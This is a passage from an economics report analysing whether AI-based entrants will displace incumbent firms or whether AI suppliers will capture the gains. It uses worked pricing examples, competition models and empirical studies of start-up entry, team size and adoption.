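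AI does little to weaken licences, and may make them more valuable. In the tax project that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, software drafts returns, and accountants correct them and approve the final filings. As software produces more drafts, the people authorised to approve them become scarcer relative to the work. However, many licences belong to individuals, whom a start-up can hire, so these licences protect the profession more than any firm in it. Incumbents have better protection where the regulator licenses the company itself, as with banks. Legal liability also helps established firms, because a client who fears a costly mistake will prefer a supplier with the money or insurance to pay for it. AI probably strengthens this advantage as long as clients find its errors hard to predict.

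Existing firms' clearest advantage seems to be distribution. In *AI startups require new strategies*, Cohen (2024) argued that many of the advantages start-ups had over incumbents in the internet and mobile booms were missing in AI, while incumbents still had mature sales channels, trusted brands and cash. Thomson Reuters, for example, already sold tax and legal information to professional firms when it launched an AI product for tax and audit in March 2025. About a year later, Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that thousands of firms were using the product and saving an average of 32 per cent of the time per task. AI search would weaken this advantage if, as the OECD expects, it made unfamiliar suppliers easier to find.

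Whether start-ups or incumbents benefit more has varied across earlier technologies. In *AI*, the investor Gil judges that start-ups took most of the value in the first internet wave and incumbents took nearly all of it in the wave of AI before today's models. Gil expects both start-ups and incumbents to do well this time.

### When data protects an incumbent

Proprietary data could give an incumbent an advantage that grows. A firm with more customers collects more data, uses the data to improve its product and so attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price while learning in this way. The value of a firm's product to a buyer is

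s + f(N)

where s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of customers the firm has served, and f(N) is what the data from them adds. Learning stops at some maximum. Once both firms have reached it, the one with the higher total wins every sale.

At first, each firm may sell below cost to gain customers and their data. In the version of the model where every customer's data improves the product for everyone, the firm that wins the first period also wins every later one. That firm may not be the incumbent. An entrant with less data can afford a bigger discount if each new customer raises its future profits by more than the incumbent's.

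An incumbent's lead in data protects it only if the returns to more data do not fall too fast. Suppose an incumbent has data from 100,000 customers, which adds $30 to what a buyer will pay, and an entrant has data from 10,000. If each customer's data adds the same amount, the entrant's data adds $3, leaving it $27 behind. If the first 10,000 customers provide $27 of the $30, the entrant is only $3 behind and can make up the difference with a small discount.

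Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give smart thermostats as an example of returns to more data falling quickly, since the device soon learns what temperatures a household likes. Self-driving cars are the opposite case, where the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy is very valuable because it covers rare and dangerous events such as dust storms. Hagiu and Wright add that for data to give a firm a lasting advantage, it must not go out of date quickly, and rivals must be unable to buy a substitute or copy the improvements by looking at the product.

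General-purpose AI weakens some old advantages in data. Hagiu and Wright point out that speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice, until developers used existing databases to train systems that worked for almost anyone. Many companies could then offer the service. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers of generative AI can likewise get training data from open sources or commercial suppliers. But that argument concerns data for training models, and a start-up can't buy a rival accountant's client files in the same way.

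Even large private records may lack the examples a firm needs to train its AI. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a company whose software arranged meetings by email, as saying that Google's huge store of messages contained no examples of an AI agent negotiating with a person. An insurer might likewise have forty years of claims but no record of why its staff approved or refused them.

The tax project shows how a firm can collect more useful data. The system compares its draft with the return the accountant finally files and groups recurring differences. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then proposes software changes for engineers to review. The share of returns with at least 75 per cent of their fields correct rose from a quarter at launch to 86 per cent within six weeks. A firm without working accountants could not easily collect these corrections. But such fast progress suggests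 that a rival with a few thousand returns could catch up on ordinary cases. Any lasting advantage from the data probably lies in unusual returns, where examples are few and mistakes are expensive.

### Why large firms may gain most

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect the most productive firms to pull further ahead. In its model, more productive firms charge less and sell more. When customers become better at comparing prices, sales move further towards these firms. The same shift can occur if a technology suits large firms better than small ones.

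Larger firms tend to spend a smaller share of their value added on wages because they tend to have higher markups. In the model, this labour share equals α/m, where α is the weight of labour in production and m is the markup. Autor and colleagues tested the account on American census data for 676 industries between 1982 and 2012. Sales became more concentrated in most of these industries, and productivity grew faster where concentration rose. The labour share fell mainly because sales moved to firms where it was already low, and much less because it fell at the average firm.

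Information technology favours large firms if much of its cost is fixed. Autor and colleagues give the example of Walmart, whose investment in tracking its supplies might not have made sense for a smaller retailer. AI could favour large firms in the same way, because although the subscription may be cheap, a firm must also pay to redesign its work and test the results, however many clients it has. If the redesign costs $1 million and saves $100 per client a year, it pays for itself within a year only at a firm with at least 10,000 clients. Gilbert's review of empirical studies finds moderate support for the idea that cheaper processes are worth more to large businesses.

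This conflicts with the OECD's argument that AI reduces the size a firm needs to be efficient. They could both be true if AI lowers the number of staff a new firm needs while raising the value of a large customer base. The census data also ends a decade before generative AI came into wide use. Autor and colleagues accept that one dominant firm can quickly replace another in a concentrated industry, so their account implies that productive firms will grow, whether old or new.

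### Buying service firms and rebuilding them

A small accounting firm may have loyal clients but no engineers. Some investors, known in the trade as "AI roll-ups", now buy many such firms and supply the engineers. According to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026), these investors want to keep the customer relationships and replace the work behind them.

Thrive Holdings, an offshoot of the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, owns more than 70 businesses. Dina (2026), in *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*, reports that its accounting arm, Current, has over 50 firms and 2,000 professionals, and that its IT arm, Shield, has about 20 companies. Shield reportedly buys between 60 and 90 per cent of each firm (SiliconANGLE, *Shield raises $100M to acquire more managed service providers*, 2026).

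A company that buys an accounting firm gets clients, licensed staff and corrections for its software. It also gets the authority to change how people work, which an outside software supplier lacks. The software mainly replaces reading documents and entering figures, which can take eight hours for a complicated tax return. One engineering team can serve all the firms the company buys, so each bears only a small part of the fixed cost.

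The best-documented results come from the tax project, which Thrive and OpenAI ran at firms in Crete, an accounting network that Thrive backs. The software processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season. Srinivasan and colleagues report that it saved about a third of preparation time and increased throughput by about half. The second figure follows from the first, because a team that needs two thirds of the time per return can do one and a half times as many. If preparation makes up half the cost of a return, saving a third of preparation time cuts the total cost by a sixth. The fall from 60 to 50 in the example was also a sixth, and it was enough for an entrant to take two thirds of the market.

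Other claims are larger and harder to judge. PYMNTS reports that Dwelly, a London start-up that buys rental agencies and manages over 15,000 properties, claims one manager can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. Shield says its tools resolve help-desk requests 36 times faster. Dina points out that nobody has audited Thrive's figures and that the company has published no baseline. The figures also measure time and accuracy, not whether the firms keep their clients or earn more profit than similar firms that stayed independent.

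The number of deals is not good evidence either. *Accounting firm M&A on the rise* (Cohn, 2026) reports that acquisitions of accounting firms rose 26 per cent in 2025 and kept rising in 2026, but attributes this to private equity in general. Some established firms are buyers themselves. *Citrin Cooperman adds AI consulting firm* (Hagy, 2026) reports that Citrin Cooperman, one of the 25 largest American accounting firms, bought the AI consultancy Rosetree Solutions and can now offer its mid-sized clients help with AI that was previously available mostly to large companies.

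A roll-up displaces the firms it buys only if their owners sold because of AI-based rivals. Clients may not notice the sale in either case, because their accountant and the firm's name may stay the same.

Independent accounting firms may not need to sell to a roll-up. Thomson Reuters reports a 32 per cent saving from a tool that any accountant can subscribe to, which is close to the third that Thrive and OpenAI report. The comparison is rough, because both figures come from the suppliers and cover different tasks. But if subscription tools remain about as good as a roll-up's own, a roll-up's advantage will have to come from redesigning the work more thoroughly than an independent firm can.

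The roll-up may not keep exclusive use of the software either. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings, and ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings* reports that OpenAI's researchers are using the partnership to train the company's models to do useful work in real businesses. If OpenAI builds those abilities into products for all accountants, Current's competitors will be able to buy access to them too.

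## The case that AI suppliers will take the profits from both

Entrants and incumbents may both lose their gains from AI if their AI supplier is powerful enough to raise its price. It then matters less which of them wins, because either would have to pay the same supplier.

A supplier could get this power by controlling models, computing or access to users. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) notes that mobile operating systems, office software and online platforms could become bottlenecks, because even an efficient AI product may struggle to reach customers without them. A supplier can also sell directly to its customers' customers, as some model developers have done in office software.

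### Usage fees and access fees

AI companies charge both usage fees, which rise with the amount of AI a customer uses, and access fees, which are fixed sums for using it at all. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a patchwork of subscription tiers, usage caps and bundles of credits.

In the running example, the entrant's unit cost is 50 and the incumbent's is 60. Suppose the entrant can't operate without AI, and its unit cost already covers what the AI costs to supply, so any fee on top is profit for the supplier. A usage fee of 5 per unit raises the entrant's unit cost to 55. The entrant's profit falls from 400 to about 278, and the price rises from 70 to about 71.7. The supplier collects about 83. The incumbent buys no AI but earns 36 more because its rival's costs have risen.

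A usage fee of 10 removes the entrant's cost advantage. Each firm then has half the market and earns about 178.

An access fee leaves the entrant's unit cost at 50, so the price stays at 70 while the supplier can take up to 400. If the fee is above 400, the entrant stays out, the incumbent remains the only seller and customers pay 80.

| Supplier charges the entrant | Price | Incumbent earns | Entrant keeps | Supplier collects |
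|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Usage fee of 5 | 71.7 | 136 | 278 | 83 |
| Usage fee of 10 | 73.3 | 178 | 178 | 133 |
| Usage fee of 15 | 75 | 225 | 100 | 150 |
| Access fee of 400 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Usage fee of 15 and access fee of 100 | 75 | 225 | 0 | 250 |

The supplier can also sell to both firms. Suppose each firm could produce at a unit cost of 60 without AI, so neither will pay a usage fee above 10 per unit. At a fee just under 10, each firm earns about 178, the price is about 73.3 and the supplier collects about 267. With no fee, each firm would have earned 278 and customers would have paid 66.7. The supplier takes the whole saving, leaving the firms and their customers about as well off as if both firms had kept the old method.

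### Athey and Scott Morton's model

The example has one possible entrant and does not include wages. Athey and Scott Morton's model includes free entry and a labour market. They presented it at a conference in September 2025. The organisers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, asked speakers to assume AI far more capable than today's (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*).

In the model, a country imports AI from a single foreign supplier and has two sectors. One, such as care homes, employs skilled and unskilled workers and uses no AI. The other, such as payroll services, has many firms selling slightly different versions of a service. Each of these firms pays a fixed cost to open and charges a fixed markup over its unit cost.

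A payroll firm either adopts AI or it doesn't. The old method needs both kinds of worker, while the AI method needs no unskilled workers at all, so a firm that adopts has

unit cost = skilled labour + usage fee

Because firms set their prices at a fixed multiple of cost, a usage fee raises prices by more than the fee itself. With a markup of 1.25, an extra fee of 4 adds 5 to the price.

The access fee affects how many firms there are. Firms enter until their profits only just cover their fixed costs, which gives

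number of firms = k × national income / (opening cost + access fee)

where k is a constant. For a given national income, an access fee as large as the opening cost halves the number of firms. Customers then have fewer versions of the service to choose from, which the model counts as a loss, and the industry becomes more concentrated.

Firms can go back to the old method, which limits what the supplier can charge. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of access and usage fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. With no access fee, the highest usage fee equals the unit cost of the old method minus the cost of the skilled labour that the AI method still needs. A higher access fee lowers this limit. So does adoption by other firms, because it puts unskilled people out of work and lowers unskilled wages, which makes the old method cheaper.

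In the usual textbook problem, where the number of firms is fixed, a monopolist keeps its usage fee low and takes its profit through an access fee. In the running example, the supplier collects 400 from an access fee but at most 150 from a usage fee. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the access fee also reduces entry and national income, so a monopolist typically uses both fees and sets them on the frontier, where firms that adopt are barely better off than if they had not.

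Workers can suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". Suppose payroll firms adopt cheap AI and their clerks look for work in care homes, where the extra applicants push wages down. The AI supplier then raises its usage fee. In many older models this would help the clerks, because firms would replace some of the expensive technology with labour. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, adoption is all or nothing, so a small increase doesn't lead firms to rehire any clerks. It does make payroll services more expensive, so the clerks' lower wages also buy less.

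This outcome depends on the rest of the economy. If care homes can easily substitute skilled for unskilled workers, a higher usage fee lowers the real wages of both. If they need the two in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled workers may gain, because skilled people leaving the shrinking payroll sector need unskilled colleagues. The loss to the country also depends on the fees going abroad, so the model fits a small importer of AI better than the United States. It still applies to the United States to the extent that few Americans share in the American suppliers' profits.

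If a regulator caps only the access fee, each firm is left with some profit, and the supplier can raise the usage fee until adoption is again only just worthwhile. In the running example, suppose the regulator caps the access fee at 100. The supplier adds a usage fee of 15, the entrant earns 100 and pays all of it as the access fee, and the supplier collects 250 from the two fees. That is less than the 400 it collected before, but the entrant still keeps nothing, and customers now pay 75 instead of 70. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to consider both fees, but warn that limiting profits too aggressively might weaken the incentive to develop better AI.

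The economist Catherine Tucker discussed the paper at the conference and published *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025) in the same volume. In *Monetizing AI* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Tucker explained the argument of a piece written for the conference. The fear that a monopolist will take all the gains from AI assumes that people pay through something like a monthly subscription, whose price can keep rising. If advertisers pay instead, the effects will be far more uneven, and Tucker thinks probably better for consumers, although nobody had yet worked out how to fund generative AI well through advertising. If firms are the main buyers, the result depends on the level of competition among suppliers and among their customers.

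Tucker's historical example is the "channels" menu in web browsers of the late 1990s. People worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a place on it, which would have raised fixed costs and left fewer producers of online content. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for most of the internet. The interviewer, Scott Wallsten, objected that people now worry similarly about who appears first in Google's results. The example is a good reason not to assume that today's prices show how AI companies will eventually make money. But Athey and Scott Morton's model is about sales to firms, and Tucker says the outcome there depends on competition.

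### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A supplier that also sells to final customers might try to shut its rivals out, which economists call foreclosure. It could do this while still selling to them, by putting its newest model in its own product months before rivals can use it, giving rivals lower usage limits, or making its own product the default. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

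The example shows the temptation. A usage fee of 5 on the entrant raised the incumbent's profit by 36, and a supplier that owned the incumbent would receive that 36 as well as the fee.

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), argued that such a supplier often has nothing to gain from foreclosure. Once the incumbent has left, the entrant is alone in the market and earns 625. A supplier with no competitors can take practically all of that through an access fee. If it instead cut the entrant off and served the market itself at the same unit cost of 50, it would also earn 625. There is only one monopoly profit, and the supplier can collect it without excluding anybody. If the entrant had a unit cost of 45, the profit available would be about 756, and the supplier would earn less by replacing it.

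A supplier's move into its customers' market can even lower prices. Suppose the supplier can charge the lone entrant only a usage fee. Its most profitable fee is 25, which earns it 312.5. The entrant then adds its own markup, so customers pay 87.5. If the supplier served the market itself, it would charge 75 and earn 625. The entrant would lose its business, but customers would pay less because the price would include only one markup.

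The single-monopoly-profit argument holds only if the supplier can take the whole profit through its fees. It may be unable to, because a start-up has little cash to pay in advance or the supplier doesn't know how much each customer earns. Suppose the supplier can charge only a usage fee and has bought the incumbent, which still uses the old method. An independent supplier would charge the entrant 15. The supplier that owns the incumbent earns the most by charging 24, which cuts the entrant's sales from 10 units to 4 and raises the price from 75 to 78. If it could charge an access fee of any size, it would earn more by closing the old business and charging the entrant up to 625.

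A supplier may also be unable to promise exclusivity. After selling its AI to one firm, it can earn more by selling to another. The first firm expects this, so it won't pay 625. Two firms with unit costs of 50 earn about 556 between them, and three earn about 469. The supplier can avoid this loss by entering the market itself and supplying nobody else. Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007) centres on this difficulty in promising exclusivity.

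Foreclosure can also protect the supplier's main business. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that a monopolist may exclude the maker of a complementary product today to stop it from competing with the monopolist's product later. An application company with millions of users has the revenue and data to train its own model, so its AI supplier might prefer to keep it small even while it is a good customer.

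Regulation can give a supplier with its own application another reason to worsen the service it provides to rivals. If a regulator holds down both fees, as Athey and Scott Morton's result might suggest, the supplier can no longer earn much from its rivals' success. Limits on fees would therefore probably have to come with rules on access.

Several of these conditions seem plausible in AI. Developers sell access to their models widely and often charge by use, and some of their customers could become competitors. But the original argument and most of the exceptions assume one supplier that customers can't do without. A payroll company that can switch to a model of similar quality within a month is in little danger if a developer cuts it off.

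### How much competition suppliers face

Model developers have many competitors. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. Many of these models could be poor and little used, so the OECD also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at a given price. The number that do rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. In the example, a fall of that size would cut the usage fee from 5 to 1 and restore most of the entrant's lost profit.

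Open-weight models limit fees further. Their developers publish the numerical settings that training produced, so any company with enough hardware can run the model and sell access to it. Suppose the entrant's unit cost would be 53 with an open-weight model and 50 with a better closed model. The closed model's supplier can then charge a usage fee of no more than 3, and the entrant keeps at least 324 of its 400. The maximum fee rises when the best closed models improve more than open-weight models do.

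Consumers also switch AI services readily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million Americans and finds that the main services keep only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rises when a company releases a major new model. Egan and colleagues expect switching to hold prices down unless the quality gaps between models grow substantially. Google cut its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, and OpenAI was considering cuts too, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

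An insurer that has built its claims department around one model can't switch as easily as someone with a monthly subscription, because it has to test the replacement on its own cases and retrain its staff. Some of the low prices may also be temporary. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all still growing, but warns that they may coexist less comfortably once market growth slows and capital becomes scarcer.

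*Generative AI* (2026), a study by the consultancy RBB Economics covering the period to October 2026, reaches a more confident conclusion. It reports that prices are plunging, the leader changes frequently, and start-ups are capturing most new revenue from applications. It recommends vigilance rather than broad regulation in advance. RBB prepared the study for CCIA, an industry association of communications and technology companies, which published it. CCIA's members include companies that such regulation could affect, but the findings on prices and changing leaders agree with the OECD's. The finding on start-ups is weaker evidence against the third prediction, because a start-up can win most of the revenue in its market and pay much of it to a model developer. Start-ups' profit margins would be more informative.

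AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, but a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a smaller bill. The OECD notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than earlier products did. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent and a task needs ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task doubles. Payments to suppliers can therefore grow while their prices fall. That growth doesn't by itself show market power, since the agent may be doing much more work.

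Competition among developers may also push them into their customers' markets. The essay *Up the Stack* compares model developers with infrastructure businesses, which have often struggled to earn good margins, while business software companies have sustained gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades. It interprets developers' attempts to lock in business customers as an effort to gain the software companies' advantages, especially high switching costs. On this account, evidence that models are becoming interchangeable doesn't settle whether developers will take the profits, because interchangeability gives them a reason to make switching harder.

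Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated than models. According to the OECD's brief, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the HHI. The three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of their market in the same year. Even if they were equal in size, the HHI would be above 1,825, just over the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. *Up the Stack* names cloud computing and chip manufacturing as the two infrastructure businesses that escaped thin margins. Cloud companies did so partly by charging customers to move their data out, and TSMC by becoming nearly the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips.

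Open-weight models don't remove this bottleneck, because they run on the same chips. If competition keeps the price of models near the cost of computing, it protects payroll companies from model developers but leaves both exposed to whoever sells the computing. The third prediction is therefore more plausible for chips and cloud than for models, though the market shares are three years old and large revenues need not mean large profits. According to figures cited by the OECD, the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. They'll have to collect a great deal from their customers just to recover that investment.

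## Are AI-based firms entering, and do they do more with fewer people?

The prediction that new firms will displace incumbents depends on three claims: that AI leads more firms to enter, that these firms need fewer people for the same output, and that they take sales from incumbents. The evidence for more entry is fairly good, at least in the United States. Many entrants also have small teams, though researchers know less about how much those teams produce. There is very little evidence yet on whether entrants are taking sales from incumbents.

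### More firms are starting

Bena and colleagues compare American industries in which AI does many of the tasks with industries in which it does few. To measure this exposure, they use the Anthropic Economic Index, which records how often people bring each of about 19,000 work tasks to Anthropic's Claude models. They combine the tasks into occupations and weight each occupation by its share of an industry's jobs:

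industry exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of jobs × exposure of occupation)

If programming jobs score 0.2 and make up 30 per cent of an industry's jobs, and all its other jobs score zero, the industry scores 0.06. Software and IT services score high, car making and healthcare fall in the middle, and delivery and mining score low.

The next step is to count new firms in industries above and below the median score, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose the number of new firms rises from 100 to 130 in the exposed industries and from 100 to 108 in the others. Entry in the exposed industries has then grown by about 20 per cent relative to the others, and researchers using this method attribute that difference to AI. Bena and colleagues find a difference of just over 20 per cent, using a commercial database of firms founded between 2020 and 2024. The estimate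 is imprecise, with a range of roughly 4 to 47 per cent based on its standard error.

Other data show smaller increases. In the Census Bureau's monthly count of business applications, Bena and colleagues find a rise of 3.8 per cent for all applications and about 6 per cent for those the Bureau expects to become employers within two years. These data divide the economy into only about 20 sectors, which mixes exposed industries with unexposed ones and may hide part of the effect. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a different measure of exposure, look only at the kind of start-up that seeks venture capital, and also find about 6 per cent more new firms in exposed markets. AI has probably raised entry, but the increase could be much smaller than a fifth.

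The comparison controls for permanent differences between industries and for anything that affects all industries equally. Exposed industries were not already pulling ahead before late 2022. The result holds without the data for 2020 and when industries with many pandemic closures are allowed their own trends, so recovery from the pandemic does not seem to explain it. Layoffs do not seem to have pushed people into starting firms either, because founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones.

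The design cannot rule out the possibility that some other event helped software-like industries from 2023 onwards. It also measures a relative change, so someone who starts a software firm instead of a delivery firm widens the gap between the two groups without adding a firm to the economy. The exposure scores come from conversations in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so programming may score high partly because so many new software firms were already using Claude. This probably does not distort the results seriously, since older measures based on job descriptions rank industries in much the same order.

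The location of the new firms supports the idea that entry has become cheaper. The increase came outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, and in counties with few specialists in the new firm's industry. But Bena and colleagues classify only about 5 per cent of AI-native start-ups as having low dependence on other companies' models, so an entry boom also gives the suppliers of those models more customers.

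*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studies 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2023, from 29,326 to 41,169, and by 2025 were nearly double their 2022 level. People working alone accounted for most of the growth, but many of them never updated their product after launching it, and teams took a growing share of the highest places in the site's rankings. Launches don't necessarily lead to companies, and the rankings reflect users' votes rather than sales. Still, the results suggest that AI has helped people launch products more than it has helped them build ones that could threaten an incumbent.

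### Smaller teams

Bena and colleagues find that after 2022 the founding-year workforce of new firms in industries exposed to AI fell by nearly a quarter relative to other start-ups, or about one person from an average of 4.6. All of the extra entry came from firms that started smaller than usual for their industry. There were enough of these firms that total employment in firms less than two years old still rose by 7.4 per cent relative to less exposed industries, though this estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Average monthly earnings in these young firms rose by about 5 per cent.

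Gupta and colleagues find no such growth in total employment. They follow 94,789 start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had already hired staff when ChatGPT arrived. Start-ups with a larger share of tasks exposed to AI cut jobs, mostly junior ones, within two quarters, and jobs at newer start-ups roughly offset the loss. The estimated cut is 8 per cent for a start-up whose tasks are all exposed. The average start-up had 31 per cent of its tasks exposed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a cut of less than 1 per cent.

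Kim and Koning study AI-native firms directly. According to Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of their study, the main sample is 2,891 start-ups that went through Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024. The study counts as AI-native the 990 that chose an AI tag in the accelerator's public directory. For a wider sample of venture-backed firms in the PitchBook database, they trained a classifier to predict AI status from company descriptions. When comparing an AI start-up with a non-AI one, the classifier scores the AI start-up higher about 81 per cent of the time. Kim and Koning then matched the firms to online employment records.

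Among the Y Combinator firms, Kim and Koning find that AI-native start-ups are 25 per cent smaller than others in the same industry and cohort. Managers and entry-level workers each make up about a 15 per cent smaller share of their staff, and their hierarchies are half a seniority level flatter. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a gap in team size of only 12 per cent in the PitchBook sample. It also gives raw Y Combinator averages of 13 employees for AI start-ups and 42 for the rest. Much of that raw gap evidently comes from differences in age and industry, since it is far smaller when Kim and Koning compare firms in the same industry and cohort.

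Building AI into the product predicts a smaller workforce, but giving staff AI tools does not seem to explain the smaller teams. AI-native firms mention tools such as GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other start-ups, but these mentions do not predict a smaller workforce. A tutoring company that sells lessons from an AI system can take on more pupils without hiring more tutors, while one that gives its tutors an AI assistant still needs more tutors as it adds pupils. Consistent with this, the gap is largest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native start-ups have about 30 per cent of the staff of comparable firms.

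These are correlations. A start-up may choose the AI tag because investors like it, and the people who found AI-native firms may differ from other founders. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that workers at these firms are more likely to be senior, to have attended elite universities and to live in Silicon Valley. A small team of such people might do well in any technology. The study compares start-ups only with other start-ups, so it does not show how an AI-native payroll company compares with a payroll company founded thirty years ago.

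### Why valuation per employee is not productivity

AI-native start-ups in the study have valuations similar to those of larger teams, so their valuation per employee is higher, by 76 per cent in the PitchBook sample. This does not prove that each employee produces more, because a valuation is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, not a measure of output relative to inputs.

In the earlier example, a business earning 400 a year was worth 8,000 if nobody would ever replace it and 1,600 if the yearly rate of replacement was 20 per cent. If it had ten employees, its valuation per employee would be 800 in the first case and 160 in the second, even though the same people would be producing the same output. A fashion for AI among investors would also raise valuation per employee without any change in output.

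Headcount also leaves out work a firm buys from outside. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year. A start-up with 15 employees that spends $1 million a year on AI has the same costs as one with 20 employees that spends nothing on it. If their sales are equal, the first has higher sales per employee but no cost advantage. An AI-native firm threatens an incumbent only if its total cost, including what it pays its AI supplier, is lower.

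Gupta and colleagues come closer to measuring output. Their more exposed start-ups became 20 per cent more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and for sales per employee. These start-ups' contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose by 64 per cent. The sales data cover fewer than half of the start-ups and the GitHub data only a fifth. The rise in sales per employee is stronger evidence than the rise in code, because more code is a weak sign of more value when software writes much of it.

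### An experiment with 515 start-ups

The strongest evidence that AI can raise a start-up's output comes from a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning showed one group of these start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and did not show this to a control group. The examples prompted the first group to look for uses of AI in more parts of their business.

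The informed start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment. Their demand for labour did not change, so they did more with about the same number of people.

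The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical start-up did. Suppose nine start-ups earn $10,000 each and one earns $100,000. If the largest goes on to earn $271,000 and the others' revenue doesn't change, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its earlier level. Such uneven gains still matter for displacement, because a few very successful entrants could harm incumbents more than hundreds of slightly better ones.

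The experiment varied what firms knew about using AI. Anyone can buy AI itself, so the results suggest that many firms with access to it do not know where to apply it. Firms that find out first would have an early advantage, but incumbents could learn from the same examples.

### How far existing firms have got

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, report figures from the Census Bureau's regular business survey. In late April 2026, 19.8 per cent of American firms had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, and 23 per cent expected to do so within six months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using it was 35.3 per cent in late March. In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question, which had covered only the production of goods and services. The last survey with the old wording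 gave 10 per cent, so part of the apparent doubling since then comes from the wider question.

Yu and colleagues also try to separate serious use of AI from talk by having a language model score the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, where materially misleading statements are illegal. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies had AI deeply embedded in the business and another 10 per cent used it in production with stated financial aims. About two thirds of these were technology companies.

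Executives give a much higher figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 per cent said their firms used AI. The measures are hard to compare because they cover different firms and define AI use differently.

| Source | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, April 2026 | American firms of all sizes | Any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
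| Census Bureau, March 2026 | American firms with 250 or more employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | 35.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | S&P 500 companies | Production use with financial aims, or deeper | 21% |
| Barrero and colleagues, 2026 | Firms in four countries | Active use, according to executives | 69% |

Even where firms use AI, it has changed little so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. If the incumbent in the running example lowered its whole unit cost by about that much, from 60 to roughly 59, it would sell about 10.5 units instead of 10 against an entrant with a unit cost of 50. If entrants do have costs a sixth lower, incumbents that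 improve only as fast as these executives expect will not catch up.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found similarly cautious plans in a survey of 734 American finance executives in late 2025. The median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $12,500. The large firms planned to spend less per employee, $258 (about $21 a month) compared with $357 at smaller firms. Both groups planned to spend more than half of the money on subscriptions, services and training. This spending is more consistent with giving staff an assistant than with rebuilding a department.

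The large firms nevertheless expected somewhat bigger gains. Their forecasts imply that AI will raise revenue per employee by 2.4 per cent in 2026, against 1.6 per cent at smaller firms. They also expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 per cent, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. Most of the gains came from better products and reaching more customers, and Baslandze and colleagues found no robust link between productivity and cutting labour costs. Executives also believed AI had helped more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The revenue may come later, or the executives may be too optimistic.

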